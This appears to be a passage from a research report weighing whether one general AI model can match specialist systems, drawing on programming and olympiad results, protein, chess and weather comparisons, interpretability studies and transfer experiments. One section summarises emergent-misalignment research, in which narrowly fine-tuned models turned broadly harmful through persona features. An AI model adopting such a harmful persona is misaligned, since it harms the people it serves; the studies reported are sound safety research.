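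Researchers often choose between methods by holding back some data and seeing which method predicts it best. Wolpert points out that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that predicts it worst would work just as well. Researchers still choose the best performer because they don't treat all possible problems as equally likely.

The theorem also applies to specialists. AlphaFold's design would do no better than any other on average across every possible relation between amino acid sequences and protein shapes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect specialists to beat generalists without an added assumption about which problems occur.

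In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average. For a finite set of equally likely problems, this happens if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that for each problem it also contains every version made by shuffling which values belong to which inputs. If the problem is to find the highest point on a map, for example, the set must also include every map made by rearranging the heights. Across all these maps, a point next to the summit is no more likely to be high than a point far from it. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people care about in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation.

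Real problems in different subjects may even have similar structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures structure by how far a computer can compress the data. At most about one random string in 524,000 has a description 20 bits shorter than the string itself, whereas real datasets compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged them as images, and trained computer vision networks on them. The networks still learned patterns that provably held for new cases, although the "images" had no spatial structure. They conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can serve many unrelated subjects.

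Wolpert warns that showing real problems to be non-uniform does not establish which method to use on them, and he regards a preference for simplicity as one more assumption about the world. Goldblum and colleagues' results make that assumption plausible for the datasets they tried, but a network can learn something about airline delays and still perform worse than one designed for them. The argument for specialists therefore has to rest on how specialists and generalists actually perform, not on a theorem.

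### Speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. A system would qualify if it could adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills rather than by a checklist of abilities, because the list of possible tasks is endless. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

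Their measure is close to the growth test, which measures how much work it takes to add the next skill. A collection of finished specialists does badly on that test. AlphaFold, for example, cannot learn to fold laundry at all. Goldfeder and colleagues partly recognise this. They write that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, and they suggest learning it from unlabelled data and building models of how the world behaves. Their ideal therefore needs something broad from which the specialists develop. They object to calling it general, but a base model that a company adapts to ten subjects would largely fit this description.

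The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public dispute over the word "general" between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. On a podcast in late 2025, LeCun argued that human intelligence only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and added that it was remarkable people had invented chess at all. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he held that brains and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in principle they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

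Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, with limited time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that the appeal to Turing machines proves little. A home computer from the 1980s is also approximately a Turing machine, and what it could compute with unlimited memory doesn't show what it can learn. However, a system can be hopeless at most conceivable problems and still be good at thousands of useful ones. Neither side's argument shows whether one model can match specialists across a list of twenty subjects, for example.

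### Programming

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) directly compares a specialist, o1-ioi, with a later general model. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, by training its general model o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a selection procedure that engineers designed for the contest. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. The procedure ran these on test inputs that the model had also generated, grouped programs that behaved alike, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

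At the contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 randomly chosen programs per problem would have scored about 156, so its selection procedure helped a good deal. But when OpenAI raised the limit from 50 to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal line of about 360. The specialist had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection procedure failed to pick them out within the 50-submission limit.

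OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model, without the contest procedure. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 395.64, enough for a gold medal within the normal submission limit. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and checked its fast program against it. It learned to do this during reinforcement learning, without engineers designing the step.

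The ratings on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, show more of what happened in between:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, with about three quarters of the gain coming from the selection procedure. The newer general model o3 then scored 510 points higher than the specialised o1. But OpenAI had trained o3 with much more computation than o1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. It also doesn't include a specialist made from o3, which would be the natural comparison.

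Goldfeder and colleagues could accept the whole result. They agree with the "bitter lesson" that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. But they distinguish this from focus, and still expect a system to benefit from concentrating on one subject. Although o3 beat the hand-designed procedure, nobody has shown that it would have been worse at programming if it had trained on programming alone.

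Engineering around a general model also continued to help. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how gpt-oss-120b, a general model with downloadable weights, was used to win gold at the 2025 contest. The system generated many programs, clustered them by behaviour and ranked them, much as o1-ioi had done.

### Olympiad mathematics

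Google DeepMind entered two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that AlphaProof was inspired by AlphaZero. It learned by trying to prove statements in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, scoring 28 points out of 42. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days.

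A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Google's general model, solved five problems for 35 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the system read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. OpenAI's experimental general-purpose reasoning model also scored 35, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), though former medallists, not contest officials, graded its solutions.

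The problems were different in the two years, so the seven-point difference may not mean much. It matters more that the later entry worked in plain language instead of on translated problems, and took a few hours instead of days of computing. But Google's entry was not an ordinary general model. Luong and Lockhart disclose that Google trained this version further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, and included advice about olympiad problems in its instructions.

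The 2026 olympiad allows a comparison of specialist and general models on the same problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a version of the Nemotron language model trained for olympiad mathematics. Official graders gave it 30 points, one above the gold line. It used about 1,464 hours of graphics-processor time to find its proofs, so it wasn't short of computing power during the contest. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, got a perfect 42. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five general models on the same problems, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both of the agent programs tested.

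*Наздогнав людей* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports a test by the investor Deedy Das in which general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI all scored the full 42 marks. So did a specialist system from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up. A contest can't show whether specialists or generalists are better when they all get full marks.

Formal proof in Lean is a harder test for a general model, because it requires exact code in an unusual language. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in a workflow that repeatedly solves, reviews and checks. With this workflow, GPT-5.6 proved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which is drawn from the Putnam, a North American university contest. The specialist Mistral Prover proved 658. The same approach reached gold-level scores in the 2026 physics, chemistry and informatics olympiads. The workflow helped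 a great deal, raising GPT-5.6 from 112 to 251 of 304 problems on another Lean test. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) likewise proved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam contest in Lean, using general models with no further training.

In *MathAdv* (2026), by contrast, the specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 came first with 21.88%, ahead of general models including GPT-5.4. Both leading specialists there worked in a loop with the proof checker, as did the workflows around GPT-5.6, so some of the apparent advantage of specialisation may come from repeated access to the checker.

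### Proteins, weather and chess

Outside mathematics and programming, specialists still have large leads. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four leading chat models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families, to write out the positions of a protein's backbone atoms from its sequence, without tools. They used 180 proteins of up to 300 amino acids and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely the predicted shape matched the real one. The models' average scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.224, while a random walk, which places each atom a step from the last, scored about 0.14.

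ESMFold, a specialist that also works from a single sequence, averaged between 0.762 and 0.905 on the three full test sets from which Liu and colleagues drew those proteins. The best specialist they tested, which also uses an alignment of related proteins, reached between 0.872 and 0.958. General models can infer some features of protein structure, but they are nowhere near producing accurate coordinates. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) found that three of them, with tools off, did well above chance at inferring structural features of twelve proteins, such as which parts touch.

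The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that no agent built on a language model matches specialised AI systems such as GraphCast and GenCast at numerical weather prediction. Those systems forecast quantities like temperature and wind across a grid.

General models play chess respectably, but not at a superhuman level. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimate GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 on the blitz scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. OpenAI has released stronger models since, but chess engines are still far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, the two leading engines. These ratings come from a separate pool of opponents, so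 the exact gap is uncertain.

The engines also keep improving. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's rating, while fourteen months of recent work on Stockfish added about 46. Leela with the new design then beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

### Breadth or spending

These results show that a specialist does not always win, at least among the systems people have built. They are consistent with a weaker claim, that specialising a general model for a task usually makes it better at that task, as o1-ioi and the prepared version of Gemini suggest. The specialist may then lose to the next general model, whose developer can specialise it in turn.

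Training computation and model size alone do not explain where general models win. Chat models that took far more computation to train than AlphaFold still predict the positions of a protein's atoms little better than chance. Bhaskar and colleagues' chess system, QUEEN, beat the leading general models with about a thousandth as many weights. Extra resources evidently have to go into something relevant to the task.

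Developers have put much of their training effort into mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. General models may therefore win in these subjects because their developers trained them hard in them, not because they also know law and chemistry. This would fit the precedent argument, in which each superhuman skill is the product of its own training. Chess seems to follow the same pattern. *Game Arena* (2026) compared ten leading general models as of February 2026 and rated Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325 in chess and Grok 4 at 773, on a scale internal to the project. Under the usual rating formula, that gap means the stronger model would take about 96% of the points in games between the two. Such a wide gap between capable models suggests that skill at chess depends on something particular in their training and doesn't simply follow from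 being good at other things.

Breadth could still contribute, because proofs and programs resemble each other and the explanations and arguments in ordinary text, so a general model can learn the relevant habits from many sources. An atmospheric grid or a list of atomic coordinates has much less in common with text. On this account, general models win on tasks where the rest of their training helps, which would also explain the pattern of results.

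To separate the two accounts, an experimenter would have to use the same amount of computation to train each of two copies of a model, one only on programming and the other on programming and many other tasks, and then compare them at programming. None of the comparisons above does this. The training, the amount of computation and the selection procedure all changed between o1-ioi and o3.

### When a general model calls a specialist

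If general models lead in only some subjects, a claim about one model superhuman at *n* tasks has to be limited to those. In late 2026 they could include olympiad mathematics and some kinds of programming, but not chess, protein folding or numerical weather prediction. The combination argument can still apply, since it needs only two skills. But a collection that includes Stockfish and AlphaFold covers tasks that the single model doesn't.

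Developers can avoid choosing between a specialist and a generalist by letting the general model call the specialist as a tool. For example, the general model can pass a protein sequence to a folding program and use the predicted structure in the rest of its work. The user gets superhuman protein structure prediction from what looks like one assistant. In this report's terms, the system is a collection with the general model as orchestrator, because the folding skill remains in separate weights.

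The survey of forecasting agents recommends holding the numerical forecast fixed when testing an agent that interprets it, so that the agent is credited only for its interpretation. Such a test could check, for example, whether warnings reach the right districts sooner. An agent that does well on it has improved the response to a storm, but it hasn't become better at meteorology.

Tool use also limits what the general model can contribute. Liu and colleagues point out that the language model's reasoning can affect a prediction only through the inputs that the folding program accepts. Suppose a biologist mentions that a protein changes shape in acid. The language model may be able to explain exactly why that matters, but it can't pass the information to a program that accepts only a sequence.

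Liu and colleagues are trying to remove this limit by connecting the two networks internally. In their system, Calpha, a language model reads the sequence along with features from a specialist protein network, and its internal activity then guides another specialist network that generates the structure. So far, including the language model has not made predictions more accurate. On chains of 300 to 600 amino acids, Calpha scored between 0.025 and 0.160 lower than a comparison system that skipped the language model, though the two also differed in their training. The language model's own score on a set of 350 general-knowledge questions also fell, from 77.4% to 70.3%. It is not yet known whether the language model's reasoning can steer a predicted shape.

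A similar connection has worked better in chess. QUEEN joins a small language model with almost no chess training to a Leela network that plays at nearly superhuman strength but outputs only move probabilities and winning chances. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained a bridge that lets the language model draw on Leela's internal activity at many stages, leaving both networks' weights unchanged. They then had the system analyse the positions after its own best candidate moves, merge the analyses into one explanation, and learn to produce that explanation directly. Seven rounds of this raised its estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster. *CHSM8* (2026) measured it at only 2354 over 200 games, on a different scale, so whether it plays at grandmaster strength is uncertain.

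QUEEN is weaker than the best engines, and a general model that called Stockfish could recommend better moves. But Stockfish returns only a score and a line of play, so the general model would have to work out why the move is good from its own understanding of chess, which is that of a player rated around 2100. QUEEN's explanations can draw on what Leela's network encodes about the position, which a list of moves leaves out.

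## Whether one model's skills rest on shared representations

QUEEN's language model needed a bridge to use what Leela's network encodes about chess, but a general model needs none between two skills that already use the same representations. The combination argument assumes that a general model's skills share representations, at least in part, while Kilov's view of language models suggests that they mostly don't.

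Two skills share a representation when the same pattern of internal activity carries the same information in both. For example, a model might use one pattern for "this quantity is decreasing" both when it reads a company's accounts and when it reads about a chemical reaction. Skills can share weights without sharing a representation, because the same weights could produce one pattern for accounts and an unconnected one for chemistry.

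To tell these cases apart, researchers look for a feature, a pattern inside the model that corresponds to a concept, and check that it is active in both tasks. A feature can be active without affecting the answer, so the decisive test is whether suppressing it, or swapping it for another, changes the model's output in both tasks.

### Features that serve several tasks

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Neurons, the smallest units of a network, are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They used it to trace which features led to an answer, then checked the result by changing activity in the original model.

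In one experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features the researchers had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers then suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of the prompt, though the inserted features had to be about six times their natural strength. Translations of the same paragraph also had more active features in common in this model than in a smaller one.

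Anthropic followed this in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its researchers looked for patterns that make the model more likely to write a particular word at some later point. For each layer $\ell$, meaning each successive stage of processing, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

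where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the network's activity at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its activity at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how far a small change in the first shifts the second, and the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts. Together with the network's last step, which turns activity into words, this gives one pattern for each word in the vocabulary. The researchers can swap two of these patterns and leave the rest of the activity alone.

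To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model has to identify the animal as a spider. A pattern representing "spider" appeared partway through the processing, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

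The researchers also made the same swap, from France to China, in several questions. The answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to the correct ones for China. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that a model with its own version of "France" for capitals, another for languages and so on would have changed at most one of these answers after a single swap.

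In wider tests, covering sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were barely present in these patterns before the swap, so the model may represent small numbers in some other form.

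Naming the capital of France and naming its language also hardly count as different skills. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature with a broader range of uses. It responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in plain sums such as 36 + 59, in a table of astronomical measurements where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended, and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's year of publication is its volume number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

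Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presents early results as comparable to remarks at a lab meeting. One feature responded to eyes in prose in several languages, in faces made of keyboard characters, and in computer code that draws a face. The code contained no labels, so the model had to infer from a circle's position that it was an eye. Suppressing a "smile" feature turned smiles into frowns in both the keyboard-character faces and the faces drawn by code.

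These experiments show that some representations serve quite different tasks, but they don't show how many do. Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those.

### Narrow training with broad effects

If skills share representations, training a model on one narrow task should sometimes change its behaviour on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security holes, and the models then behaved harmfully in areas unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, so training one network could not change how another behaved.

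The broad effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. So the model apparently generalized from the intentions of whoever was writing the code, not from the code itself.

The 2026 work then looked for what produces the effect inside the model and found a small set of patterns related to the character the model adopts. These patterns were common to four unrelated areas of harmful training and existed before any of that training took place. When the researchers removed them from the model's activity throughout the narrow training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training produced rates of up to 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the broad effect stronger.

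*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same result in four models with downloadable weights. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model caused up to 62% of its answers to be misaligned, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behavior almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

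This is good causal evidence that training in one area can affect something the model uses in many others. But the shared element is a character, which affects nearly everything a model writes. An actor playing a villain will talk differently about medicine and money without knowing any more about either. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence against the idea that a model stores its conduct separately for each subject, but it provides little evidence about whether knowledge of chemistry has anything in common with knowledge of law.

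### Separate neurons and duplicated concepts

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues report evidence for more separation. They gave six language models 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers, and kept the 0.1% that contributed most.

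Tasks in the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks in different areas shared 3.0%. When the researchers disrupted the top neurons for one task, accuracy on another fell by 25.9 percentage points if both tasks came from the same area and by 2.5 points if they came from different areas. GPT-2, an old model that cannot do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Competence seems to bring more separation between tasks here, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that the more capable model shared more between languages.

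Han and colleagues' areas are broad. Mathematics and code fall in the same area and share many neurons, which fits the strength of general models in both. Even the 3.0% overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of this size would share at most about 0.1% of their neurons. The method also favours finding separation, because it selects neurons whose activity differs between 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. It therefore excludes neurons that do the same work on both problems, however much the model depends on them.

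In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five small models and found that how much the tasks appear to share depends on the size of the components compared. Unrelated tasks relied on mostly the same large components, each made up of many neurons. With one of their two methods, disabling the large components for another task hurt performance almost as much as disabling a task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points. With single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

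Li and Subramani add that a shared component does not necessarily mean the model solves the tasks in the same way. In one model, one of the components that all six tasks used mostly attends to the beginning of the text. Their two methods for identifying components also disagreed. For the same task, the sets of large components that the two methods identified overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than the 0.56 overlap that one of the methods found between different tasks.

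A network might also hold several copies of what ought to be one concept. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) suggests that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" representations, in which the network splits one concept into redundant pieces, and that these pieces become entangled with pieces of other concepts. Behaviours that ought to be independent then interfere with each other in arbitrary ways. If so, a model could look skilled in two subjects and still have no common concept connecting them.

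Some of Anthropic's own results fit this. In the workspace experiments, the researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the passage's language in at least two forms, and editing one doesn't change the other.

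The arithmetic in Lindsey and colleagues' study also looks more like a set of local rules than one general procedure. To add 36 and 59, the model estimates the rough size of the sum along one path, looks up the last digit along another, and combines the results. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The model uses the same last-digit lookup for citations and star tables, so a skill made of local rules can still be shared across tasks if the rules themselves are shared.

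### Whether mixture-of-experts networks divide work by subject

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts networks. Each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. This saves computation because most of the weights stay idle for any given token. If one expert handled chemistry and another law, the network would resemble a collection of narrow systems with a router in front. It would also fit the exception that Goldfeder and colleagues make for general systems that recover specialisation internally.

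The name "expert" is misleading. In 2024, researchers studying the model Mixtral compared text from different sources and found little systematic difference in which experts received it. Routing seemed to follow syntax more than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the analysis on a newer model and finds that, for most pairs of expert and source, the expert's share of the tokens is close to chance. It suggests that each expert may cover unrelated, very small topics, so the differences between experts average out when researchers sort text into broad subjects.

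Other models show more division. According to the survey *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), OLMoE's developers reported strong specialisation, with some experts concentrating on particular parts of the training data. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on exam questions from many subjects and found both sharing and specialisation. A small "standing committee" of experts handled most of the work in every subject, especially syntax and the structure of reasoning, while other experts supplied subject knowledge.

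Neurons within an expert can also specialise by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identifies neurons that serve one subject inside experts that serve several. For every subject, in each layer studied, some experts hold more than their proportionate share of these neurons.

Even an expert that handled only chemistry would be less isolated than a separate chemistry program that a router sends questions to. The network's router selects experts separately for each token at each layer, so a single sentence passes through many experts. Each expert adds its output to a shared stream of activity, which every later component can read.

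### Similar representations in separate models

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models improve, their internal representations converge on a single picture of the world, even if the models have different designs or learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images. Huh's team tested this by measuring whether different models place the same items close together, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025).

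Convergence would support the combination argument by making it more plausible that a single network finds common structure in unlike subjects. But it would also weaken the argument, because separately trained systems would develop similar representations too, and shared representations would no longer distinguish the single model from a collection.

Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects the similarity scores for inflation caused by model size and the number of layers compared. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction removes most of the growth in overall similarity. As models get larger, the nearest neighbours of each item still increasingly match across models, but the distances between items do not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle*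 that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend, so they regard the matter as open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity between models therefore comes from their common design. The trained models were most similar in how they take in a problem, but not in how they reason about it.

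Two networks with similar representations do not share them in the sense of the swap experiments, because changing "France" to "China" in one network has no effect on the other. Similarity could still make separate networks easier to connect.

### The general factor in test scores

There is also evidence from behaviour, since models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same in people over a century ago and summarised it with a general factor, a single score per person that captures as much of the variation across all the tests as possible. Some take this pattern as a sign of one underlying ability.

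An invented example with four models shows how the calculation works and how it can mislead.

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 30 | 40 |
| Older model B | 40 | 30 |
| Newer model C | 70 | 80 |
| Newer model D | 80 | 70 |

The models' scores in mathematics and law have a correlation of $r = 0.88$. With two tests, the general factor accounts for $(1 + r)/2$ of the variation, here 94%. Yet within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. The factor is large only because both subjects improved between generations, which would happen even if the developers had trained the models separately in each subject.

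Estimates for real models are nearly as high. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks and finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70% and finds up to two more factors beyond what chance would produce. In people, one factor typically explains 40% to 60%.

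*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. On a slightly different set of tests, the share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four later ones, which could mean that models are specialising. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this. With only four, the first factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated.

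The research group Epoch AI takes up the same confound in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. One factor accounted for about half the variation in its data. This could be because a single ability lies behind many tasks and developers can only raise it as a whole (a "deep" world), or because developers work on many unrelated abilities that customers want (a "contingent" world). Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both.

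Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker factor. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The wide gap in chess strength between otherwise capable general models is also evidence for the contingent world.

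Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between models' rankings on benchmarks of the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. If skills were independent and developers improved them separately, one might expect a bigger gap. But the models span several years, and a model from 2025 will outrank one from 2019 on almost any test, so the rankings would correlate even if the skills were independent. More scores of this kind cannot settle whether the skills rest on shared representations. To settle that, somebody has to train a model in one subject only and measure how its performance in other subjects changes.

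### Sharing without combining

Even if two skills share many representations, a model may fail to use them together, just as most people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments did not connect the fortress with the tumour. Anthropic's workspace experiments found something similar when a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, a task that requires tracking how many characters it has written. During the task, no number appeared in the patterns that the researchers can read and swap, and swapping numbers there did not affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the number appeared, the model answered correctly, and a swap changed the answer. The information had been in the network throughout, but it became available for other uses only when a question called for it. Combining two subjects might likewise require the model to generate the right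 question.

Combining skills also does not always depend on these internal patterns. When the researchers suppressed the most active patterns, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, so written steps can evidently substitute partly for a shared internal store.

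The two-step questions show that a model can combine facts. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' experiments, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas identified the state as Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. But Dallas, Texas and Austin appear together in many documents, and the model also linked Dallas directly to Austin. Combining two skills that a model has never practised together is much harder, and shared representations alone don't guarantee that it can.

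## Transfer between skills, and general models built from specialists

If two skills use the same representations, a network trained in one should need fewer examples to learn the other. Researchers call this transfer, a term that covers any change in performance on one task caused by training on another, including a decline.

### How much sharing can save

Suppose that forming a set of representations takes $C$ examples, and that learning to use them for one task takes $c$ more. If $T$ tasks can all use the same representations, a network trained on all of them forms these only once, so each task costs about

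$$\frac{C}{T} + c .$$

If $C$ = 1,000,000, $c$ = 1,000 and $T$ = 100, each task needs $C/T + c$ = 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 examples. A network trained on a single task would need $C + c$ = 1,001,000 examples, 91 times as many.

The saving depends on the tasks sharing structure, and it shrinks sharply if even a small part is not shared. Suppose only 90% of the million examples are useful to every task, and each task needs 100,000 examples of its own to replace the rest. Each task then requires 9,000 + 100,000 + 1,000 = 110,000 examples, and the saving falls from 91-fold to 9-fold. The formula also leaves out negative transfer, which would raise this number further.

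Even when the condition holds, the resources needed to add a task level off at $c$, so by the growth test this is a large difference of degree. Specialists copied from one base model get the same reduction. Any advantage that a single model has over them must arise after pretraining, when training in one subject changes its scores in others.

### Training in one subject and testing in others

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this with open language models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family. All four used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one, and training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

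$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}} ,$$

where $R$ is the answer's own mark and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore works on things the model already gets right occasionally.

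Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a training set that covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, where the model must predict what a program does without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time and tested them in all six.

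Models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained in other subjects, but improved much at logic, simulation and tables only when trained in the same subject. In mathematics and code, training in other subjects helped mostly on easier tests. It helped considerably less on AIME, a hard American school competition, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring that knowledge out.

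They also trained a model on all six subjects together, and in each subject it did about as well as a model trained on that subject alone, or better. This comparison is fairer than the one between o1-ioi and o3, because the base model is the same. But the mixed run used six times as much data in total, with the same amount per subject. The result shows that adding the other five subjects did little harm, but not whether it helped as much as adding 15,000 more examples from the subject itself would have.

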